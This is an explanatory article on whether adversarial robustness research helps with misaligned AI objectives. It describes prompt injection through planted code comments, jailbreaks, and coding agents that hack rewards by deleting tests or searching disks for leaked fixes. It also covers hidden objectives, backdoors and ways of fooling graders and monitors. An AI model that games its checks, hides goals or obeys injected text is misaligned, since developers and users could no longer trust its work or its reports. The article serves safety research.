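# Has adversarial robustness research helped with misaligned objectives?

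## The two problems and how they came to be linked

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to behave correctly on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. Research on it in deep neural networks began with image recognition in 2013 and now extends to chatbots and software agents. A misaligned objective is a different kind of failure, in which developers reward a system for the wrong thing, or the system learns a goal they did not intend, and it then competently pursues a result they did not want. Since at least 2016, some AI safety researchers have expected robustness research to help with misaligned objectives. Others think the two problems have become less related, or that a well-aligned system should not need the help.

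### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Given a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier return $l$ for $x + r$, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimization routine, which succeeded on every network and picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

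Random noise harms a network much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right, but it got none of the adversarial versions right even though their changes were far smaller. Some of the adversarial digits also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on an entirely separate set of pictures, so the fault was not limited to one badly trained network.

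Image researchers use small changes for convenience, but the idea of an adversarial example doesn't require them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred a wider definition, which includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Under this definition, a spammer who misspells the words a filter looks for has made an adversarial example, and has no reason to keep the email similar to any other email. Most attacks on language models are adversarial examples only in this wider sense.

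### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it to respond correctly to them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small network, but their search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast one. A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. No single pixel changes much, but the effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels.

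They then trained a network on ordinary and altered digits with equal weight, computing new alterations as the network changed. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% or higher, so the benefit came from searching for bad cases rather than from variety.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the whole procedure in one formula:

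$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)\,\text{from}\,\mathcal{D}}\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\,\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its correct answer, $\delta$ for a change to the input, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the allowed change that makes the model most wrong. The outer minimum is training, a search for the parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Mądry and colleagues approximated the attack by taking many small gradient steps and moving back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step left it. Under the strongest attacks they ran, their best networks were still 89% accurate on digits and 46% accurate on a harder set of small colour photographs.

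To use the formula, the trainer has to choose the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$ in advance and know the correct answer $y$ for the altered input as well as for the original. Both are easy in image work. $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change below some size, and $y$ stays the same as for the original picture, because a change too small to see does not turn a 3 into a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Critics of the link between the two problems emphasize that for a system that writes software or advises a business, there may be no nearby example to copy from.

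The protection also covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' defence for digit recognition, which nobody had yet broken with perturbations in that set. They changed only the background of each image, with no limit on how visible the changes could be. A person could still read every digit, but the network's robustness to this attack was 0%.

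### One coding assistant, three adversaries

Developers can train a coding assistant, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model being trained is called the policy because it chooses the actions, and whatever does the scoring is called the grader. A grader can be a person, a program, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human preferences to score outputs. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests. The assistant gets a snapshot of a project and a description of a bug, and it earns the reward if the tests pass after its edits. Gui (2026) noted in *Coding or Cheating?* that grading with tests scales well because it needs no human judgment.

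Suppose an outsider plants a comment in a library that a coding assistant's user later imports. The comment recommends pasting visitors' input straight into database queries, an old and dangerous mistake. When the user asks the assistant to finish a file, the assistant treats the comment as an instruction, and the user ships code with a security hole. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, gave ten fairly small coding models tasks that contained an insecure instruction of this kind, and 77% to 92% of the completions had a security weakness of at least medium severity. On ordinary tasks the figure was 2% to 5%, but those tasks used different code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the comment. Real attacks still seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found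 43 in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted only attacks in text that the site does not display to human readers.

The outsider can also be the user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as writing ransomware when the request is presented as a scene in a novel. Munir and colleagues pointed out that a jailbreak seeks content the model should plainly refuse, whereas insecure code looks like any other code, so the model has no such cue. In their example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from China, refused a direct request for code that lets users set their own administrator attributes, but wrote the same flaw when the request was written as a to-do comment in unfinished code. In both prompt injection and jailbreaks, someone outside the company chooses the input that causes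 the failure, and the assistant's goal may be exactly the one its developers wanted.

The next failure happens during training and needs no outsider. The assistant meets a bug it cannot fix, but it has access to the tests. It deletes the failing test, or writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The trick earns the reward, so training makes it more likely next time. The developers wanted a working program but rewarded passing tests, which is reward misspecification. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting such a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task. The adversary is the policy being trained, and its target is the grader. This requires no malice, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, whether it is a trick or an honest repair.

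Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy, such as passing tests, leads to poor performance on the true reward, which captures what the developers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad. The theorem covers which policies exist, but not how often training finds the bad ones, which is an empirical question.

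Gui gave nine current models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects. He cut off network access and removed every trace of the published fixes, but nearly all the models searched for them anyway, first in the project's history, then in the raw storage beneath it, then across the whole disk. Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Gui infers that the others picked up the habit in training environments that did leak answers, which is plausible, but he did not observe their training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that hardening a training environment beforehand cannot remove all such shortcuts, because they depend on how a policy gathers information.

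Even with a perfect grader, the assistant could learn the wrong goal. Suppose the developers repair the tests until only genuine fixes pass in training. The assistant may have learned to fix the user's software or to make the checker report success, and its training scores would be the same either way. If it learned the second goal, the failure appears after release, in a project with weak tests, where the assistant uses all its skill to satisfy the checks and leaves the bug in place. This is goal misgeneralization, which Shah, Varma and colleagues defined in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) as a robustness failure in which a learned program "competently pursues an undesired goal" that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. They stressed that it can happen even when the specification is correct. In a standard toy example, retold in *Superintelligent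 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game-playing agent is rewarded for collecting a coin but learns to run to the end of the level.

This differs from ordinary confusion in unfamiliar surroundings because the system is still competent. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination.

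The adversary here is the finished model, although the word fits loosely, because a model can have a different goal from its user's without working against anyone. It fits better when the model has a hidden objective, a goal that it conceals or acts on only in some circumstances. For example, the coding assistant might write honest repairs when it sees signs of an evaluation and game the checks the rest of the time, so its evaluations would show no problem. People can also plant conditional behaviour on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues described backdoors, which an attacker inserts during training so that the model behaves well except when it meets a particular trigger. In Gui's records, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably inside a benchmark, but it made no attempt to hide its search for the leaked fix.

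### How researchers joined the two problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed reward hacking among five research problems and wrote that a learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". They observed that the policy may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is static and cannot respond. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, which would find its own errors by searching for situations that the system rated highly and a human would rate low. This roughly matches the min-max formula, with a person supplying the correct answer. They added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the policy, "in a somewhat subtle sense".

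"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests ordinary adversarial training for graders that are themselves neural networks, but notes that this could address only a subset of reward hacking. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess closes its eyes. The robot needs no strange pattern of pixels to do this, because the reward depends on what it sees rather than on whether the room is clean.

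Amodei and colleagues never built the self-checking grader. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) pointed this out and added that relying on human labels would have made the grader expensive. The two problems remained linked anyway. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, a post on game-playing agents, warned that adversarial examples in a learned reward could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, listed robustness to adversaries alongside reward gaming and cited Szegedy and colleagues for the former.

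*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identified a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one possible source of reward hacking. It also noted that a policy has to produce misleading observations through its own actions in its environment, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can often submit any pixels they like. The paper treated reward tampering as a separate problem. An agent that tampers bypasses or changes the reward model, so making the model more accurate does not prevent tampering.

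Robustness researchers also drew the connection. Gilmer and colleagues called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues had used the same law to explain one source of reward hacking. By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues, including the robustness researcher Nicholas Carlini, were presenting robustness, monitoring and alignment as parts of a single field of machine-learning safety. Robustness papers could now cite AI safety as a motive, but that does not show they contributed to it.

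### Four senses of transfer

Robustness research could contribute in several ways. One is technique transfer, in which researchers apply a robustness procedure to a problem of misaligned objectives. For example, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data as examples to reject.

A tool transfers when people use a failure search to find flaws in a grader or a policy, whether or not they train on the results. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes a "hack agent" that probes coding environments for leaked solutions and other exploitable weaknesses. The agent resembles the grader that Amodei and colleagues imagined, but software testers have worked in a similar way for decades, so the resemblance does not prove that robustness research influenced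 the agent's design.

A lesson is knowledge about how defences fail. Gilmer and colleagues recalled that Carlini and David Wagner had broken many published detectors of adversarial examples. The detectors could catch attacks designed without them in mind, but an attacker who acts after a defence is in place can design around it. Anyone who builds a monitor for hidden objectives can use that lesson without reusing any code.

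In the most demanding sense, robustness research helps only if making a model robust also gives it better objectives. If the developers train the coding assistant until planted comments no longer mislead it, the min-max formula gives no particular reason to expect that it will delete fewer tests, because the deletions were never a response to anything in $\mathcal{S}$. Similar hopes have done poorly even within image research. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended small pixel changes as a toy problem whose solution might generalize, but four years later Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, reported that the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

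Adversarial training could therefore help with misaligned objectives even if robustness to jailbreaks does not. For example, a company could use it to harden its reward model and get an assistant that hacks its reward less, while its work against jailbreaks leaves the assistant's objectives unchanged.

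## The case that robustness research helps

Supporters of robustness research argue that a policy in training acts as an adversary to its grader because it can gain reward from the grader's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) makes the most ambitious version of this claim, that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". If the model becomes hard enough to game, doing what people want may be the easiest way for a policy to score well.

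A reward model can be robust by the usual standard of image research, meaning that small changes to the input don't change its output, and still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose it scores flattering answers above honest ones, however anyone rewords them. A policy that optimizes this score will still learn to flatter. Robustness would prevent this only if it meant that the scores matched human values on every output the policy could find, and building such a reward model would require solving most of the problem of specifying values. Partial progress could still be useful, because a policy that encounters fewer exploitable errors in training has fewer exploits to learn.

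### Main systems and their helpers

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, extended the argument beyond reward models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for aligning AI use helper models to train or check the system that developers will eventually release. If that system can exploit its helpers, these proposals fail.

FAR.AI asked how capable the main system would be of exploiting the helper, and how much incentive it would have to do so. Its capability depends on its computing power and the information it has about the helper, which could range from a general idea of the design to the full source code and weights. Its incentive is strongest when it is trained on the helper's verdicts. FAR.AI's ratings are subjective.

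| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

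People can correct a learned reward model during training, but the main system may find errors faster than people can fix them. It may also learn to fool the people making the corrections. FAR.AI pointed to a known case in which a system learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it had not.

Scalable oversight uses AI to help human judges. In debate, for example, two models argue against each other in front of a judge. This help should make people harder to fool, but FAR.AI rated the risk just as high, because the main system could still find outputs that mislead both the person and the model assisting them.

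In imitation learning, the main system copies demonstrations, so it gains little from a helper's errors. The nearest equivalent of reward hacking is overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its examples. FAR.AI considered that fairly harmless. But imitation learning is limited to about human performance.

Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal for getting past that limit. A model trained on human demonstrations answers hard questions by asking copies of itself smaller questions, and developers then train a new model to imitate the group's answers. FAR.AI rated the model's incentive to make its copies fail as low, because the model has a reason to avoid questions that would do so. It rated the model's ability to make them fail as high, because a model may know its own weaknesses well and one corrupted answer could affect the rest.

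Auditing tools search for a main system's failures or inspect its internal workings, and their findings don't have to be used in its training. In practice the findings still have some influence on training, because a company whose expensive model fails one check will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon the model. Each new attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes the check without being any safer.

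FAR.AI worried much less about outsiders exploiting an aligned main system, since such a system might be able to repair itself. Its argument therefore mainly supports hardening graders and auditing tools, and only secondarily supports work on jailbreaks.

### Great skill without robustness

The argument also assumes that helpers will keep having exploitable errors as they become more capable. FAR.AI's main evidence for this assumption comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

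KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

Go programs usually learn by playing themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its response to a position, but could not see the network's weights. A policy trained against a fixed reward model is in a similar situation.

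Training their first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary tricked a version of KataGo that did not look ahead into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the whole ring was about to be captured. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only somewhat, as the new adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

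These adversaries won by exploiting specific weaknesses in KataGo, not by being good at Go, since human amateurs could beat them. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues had chosen Go because they expected programs trained solely to beat an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit.

The follow-up paper *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

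KataGo's developer had already added one defence, a form of adversarial training in which a small share of practice games began from positions that showed the ring trick. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and its win rate rose to 92% with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

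Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. They then trained a separate attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096, so the repeated training had given some protection.

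Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design was causing the weakness. The new program reached professional strength but still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring adversary.

These experiments are good evidence that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness, and for now they are the best evidence that graders need to be more robust. They also suggest that adversarial training, the standard technique, may not make graders robust enough. It took little computing power to defend against any fixed attack this way, but the defense failed to carry over to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to deal with than the original. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggested that faster attack methods, or training against a varied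 population of opponents, might do better.

A grader has one advantage over a Go program. Its developers are also training its adversary, the policy, so they can limit what the policy learns about the grader or stop the training. FAR.AI put more hope in advantages of this kind than in robustness itself. It gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's), 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It set a deliberately low standard for a solution, under which attackers could still cause bounded losses but could not in practice cause a catastrophe.

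FAR.AI therefore preferred fault-tolerant alignment, its term for methods that still work when some of the helpers have flaws. Developers could prevent the main system from querying its auditing tools, or use several very different tools so that at least one is likely to flag a problem. They could limit how hard the main system optimizes the helper's score. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the corrected helper, so that a successful trick would do no lasting damage. FAR.AI considered robustness research itself worthwhile, but thought the field was crowded and had made only modest progress.

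*The Hammer and the Nuke*, a personal blog post, tries to extend the case to reward tampering, in which a policy changes the reward signal itself. Let $R_t$ be the intended reward at time $t$, and let $\nu_t$ be the difference between that and the reward the policy $\pi$ actually receives. Robustness researchers usually imagine an outsider who chooses $\nu$ to hurt the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (R_t+\nu_t)\Bigr]$$

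A policy that tampers chooses $\nu$ in its own favour, so the minimum over $\nu$ becomes a second maximum. The post concludes that training a policy to withstand harmful corruption of its reward would not stop it from seeking corruption that benefits it. This seems right. The post also recommends policies whose actions do not depend on the state of the reward hardware, on the grounds that they would have no incentive to tamper. That condition does not rule out tampering, because a robot that overwrites its reward register at every step, whatever the register contains, also meets it.

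### Failures too rare to show up in testing

Even if developers could judge a model's behaviour perfectly, the model might still fail in rare cases. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, divided alignment into two parts, a division he credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One part is telling good behaviour from bad, and the other is making sure that a model never behaves catastrophically once it is in use. Ziegler explained that judging an action well might take several people or many runs of a model, which developers could do during training but not for every action after release. A few bad actions by a highly capable model might be enough to cause irreversible harm.

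*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) considers a case where people check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but the released model produces hundreds of millions. If the model fails catastrophically once in ten million outputs, people who check 50,000 at random have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure, but 300 million outputs in use would contain about 30. Someone therefore has to search for failures deliberately.

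Searching for an agent's failures can be far more efficient than testing it at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method that uses data from weaker versions of an agent, which fail more often, to predict where the finished agent will fail. It found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in simulated driving, and 3,100 times fewer with a simulated walking humanoid. With random testing, finding one failure could take more resources than training the agent. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where the weaker versions failed. That is plausible for crashes and falls, but less so for a model that starts hiding a goal only once it is capable enough.

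Ziegler connected rare failures to misaligned objectives by considering a model with a hidden objective. Such a model could behave well until it saw a clear sign that it was no longer in training. An adversarial search might expose it by producing a convincing version of that sign. Or the model could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably not fail in training but would eventually fail in use. Developers would then also need extremely low failure rates on ordinary inputs. Filan suggested that the model might instead steer the world into an untested situation and misbehave only there. Ziegler replied that steering the world for that purpose would already be unacceptable behaviour, which the overseers should detect and stop.

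That reply depends on one of the argument's assumptions, that overseers can recognize a catastrophe in any example they examine. Ziegler and colleagues stated this assumption and chose a task that met it fairly well, filtering physical injuries out of short stories. Their adversarial training made failures harder to find but did not eliminate them. A catastrophe is much harder to recognize when the dangerous action looks like good work, as a large program with a subtle flaw might.

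The search must also cover the inputs that cause catastrophes. Ziegler and colleagues gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with 80 zeros in binary, which happens for about one input in $10^{24}$. A hash is practically impossible to predict without computing it, so an attacker who could only try inputs would almost certainly never find such an input, although one who could inspect the model's weights might notice the rule.

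### From determined attackers to bad luck

A thorough search for failures could also protect against accidents. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, considered a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. But if a powerful attacker tries to make the system misbehave and cannot, that is strong evidence that it will not misbehave by chance.

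The reasoning is that an average can never exceed a maximum. In the notation of the min-max formula, for any probability distribution $P$ over the allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\bigl[L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\bigr]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

If developers can keep the right-hand side small, they don't need to know how often each situation will arise. This is attractive because nobody can predict everything that a widely used system will encounter.

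A failed attack does not prove that the right-hand side is small, however, because a better attacker may find a worse input. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. The bound is therefore only as convincing as the search for bad inputs, unless someone proves mathematically that no worse input exists.

As with adversarial training, the protection covers only situations in $\mathcal{S}$. Robustness to small changes in an image therefore guarantees little, although Carlini and colleagues thought it nearly certain that a system that fails under small changes will also fail under realistic attacks. For the coding assistant, searching through misleading comments would not cover projects with weak tests, where a wrongly learned goal might become apparent.

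The loss $L$ also has to be high when the assistant misbehaves. If $L$ measures only whether the tests pass, an assistant that deletes a failing test has a low loss, and even an exhaustive search would find no problem. The bound can cover situations that nobody has tried, but only for misbehaviour that $L$ measures.

### Vision as a small version of alignment

Some robustness researchers also see robust vision as a small, checkable version of alignment. People can easily recognize a tortoise but cannot write down how they do it, so developers train a network on labelled pictures instead. The network then agrees with people on nearly all new pictures, but adversarial examples expose disagreements that random testing almost never finds.

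Developers convey human values in a similar way, through examples and ratings, so a model could agree with people on every standard test and still disagree badly elsewhere. Vision is a convenient place to study this problem because researchers can check an answer by looking at the picture and already have established benchmarks. On this view, if researchers cannot reliably teach a model human judgment about pictures, they have little reason to expect success with human values.

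The analogy fits graders best, because a grader also turns an input into a verdict that people can compare with their own. It fits policies less well. A method that gave the coding assistant perfectly human perception would help it read a screenshot of a bug report, but would not determine whether it then fixed the bug or deleted the test. FAR.AI conceded that most known adversarial examples look like a system misunderstanding something basic about the world rather than skillfully pursuing a wrong goal.

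## The case that alignment should not depend on robustness

If robust vision is a small version of alignment, its history is discouraging. Some researchers conclude from this history that alignment plans should not require any model to be robust. Others reach the same conclusion by arguing that an AI will search for errors in a grader only if its developers give it the goal of getting high grades, so developers should give it a different goal.

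### Nine thousand papers on one problem

Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many published defences, used his field's history as a warning to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on FAR.AI's website. Researchers had written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, yet they still could not reliably stop a classifier from mistaking a slightly altered cat for guacamole, a distinction any five-year-old could make.

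Defences for image classifiers ought to be easy to check. An attack uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it. This surprised Carlini, who came from computer security, where people have to find the bugs in a compiled program one by one. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break image defences on their own, notes that researchers usually consider these defences much easier to break than conventional security systems.

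Even so, researchers often evaluated their defences badly. Carlini gave the example of a defence from a top computer security conference earlier that year. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, but when he ran the paper's own attack on a subset of them, accuracy rose to 100%. Carlini then changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

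One bad paper doesn't discredit a field, so Carlini also looked at the best work. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, rose in roughly a straight line up to 2020, when researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness. On that trend, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but it had levelled off.

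It has risen only slightly since. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74%, three points above the previous record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the field's main leaderboard with ordinary ones, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model among them scored 75%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much the standard method would improve with more computing power. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data, and from the results they projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

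But people shown the attacked pictures also got only about 90% right, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like what their labels said. The min-max formula assumes that the correct answer $y$ stays the same for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, which was false for these pictures. The five-year-old would therefore fail part of the test too, and the best classifiers are about 15 points short of human performance rather than 25.

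Robustness has also improved more than the plateau suggests. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network correctly classified 46% of photographs of this kind under attacks weaker than those researchers use now. Accuracy under attack has since risen by almost 30 percentage points, largely because researchers improved adversarial training. Carlini conceded that the problem may have been too hard, since it gives the attacker complete access to the model and control over every pixel. Developers who can't meet that standard may still be able to make a reward model that is too hard for one policy to exploit with limited access and training time.

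Carlini advised against choosing an alignment problem that is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". A plan that works only if some network is right about every input an adversary can find is at least as hard as the adversarial example problem for images, because it includes that problem. FAR.AI's preference for fault-tolerant methods follows the same reasoning. The advice doesn't apply to a plan that can tolerate occasional errors, so the historical argument is strongest against proposals that need a grader with no exploitable flaws.

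Small image perturbations can also fool a model whose objective is not misaligned. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques more than a decade old to mislead commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attempts to make six models misidentify people or overlook sexual content succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. The models answered honestly about what they took the pictures to show, so better objectives would not have prevented the mistakes.

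### Why language is harder to evaluate

After the talk, Adam Gleave, who co-authored the Go experiments, suggested to Carlini that text might be easier to defend than images. An image can consist of a million numbers that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts, while a prompt might contain a thousand words, each drawn from a list of about 100,000 options. Carlini agreed that the problem might be easier to solve, but he worried that nobody would know if they had solved it. He could find out within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

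Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't write down the loss $L$. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but no mathematical function returns 1 whenever a chatbot explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even if one existed, an automatic search couldn't measure its progress from a yes or no. Researchers therefore use a substitute they can calculate, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing. A defence that withstands a search that uses this substitute may still fail when someone asks in another way. The search is also harder because text is discrete, so an attacker can't follow a gradient to change a word slightly, as they can with the brightness of a pixel.

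The set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$ is no easier to define. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues explain that image researchers limit the size of a change because a large one can alter the right answer. If someone replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is correct. For a language model, a ban on bomb instructions applies whatever the user writes, so $\mathcal{S}$ contains every possible prompt. They consider the counterargument that this makes the task simpler, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in all circumstances. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to say what the model must never produce.

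Researchers testing defences for image models could check their evaluations by running an attack with no limits. An attacker who may change an image as much as he likes can swap it for a different image, so the attack has to succeed, and if it fails, the evaluation must be broken. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that language researchers can't rely on this check, because automated attacks often failed against language models even with no limits. A failed attack could therefore mean that the defence is good or that the attack is weak.

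Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and it can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four models. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Some attacks had mainly found answers that the judge wrongly flagged as harmful, which is reward hacking in the evaluation. Some published attacks therefore look stronger than they are. The study measures false alarms much better than missed harms because people labelled only flagged answers.

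A bad evaluation can also make a defence look better than it is, in ways that a stronger attack would not reveal. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the attack, prompts, guardrail and judge stayed the same, and only the text that filled a slot inside the system changed. Depending on that text, the guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test settings or in none.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented attack algorithms that outperform all of the 30-plus existing ones in its comparison. This result weakens Carlini's claim that language researchers have no automatic way to test a defence, but it doesn't give them a definition of harm.

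### Old errors in new defences

Schwinn and colleagues argue that language-model researchers are repeating the mistakes of image research. Later studies bypassed more than 50 image defences from leading conferences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Schwinn and colleagues blame a focus on benchmark scores over careful evaluation, and think the consequences could be worse this time because language models are more capable and more widely used.

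Schwinn and colleagues also complain that benchmarks mix up alignment and robustness. Some robustness benchmarks, for example, count it as a failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text. If a model's developers never trained it to avoid this, it may copy text for anyone who asks, and its low score doesn't measure how it behaves under attack. They recommend studying narrower tasks with clear answers, such as whether an attacker can get a model to reveal a hidden key. This would make progress easier to measure, though they acknowledge that success on such tasks might not carry over to real attacks.

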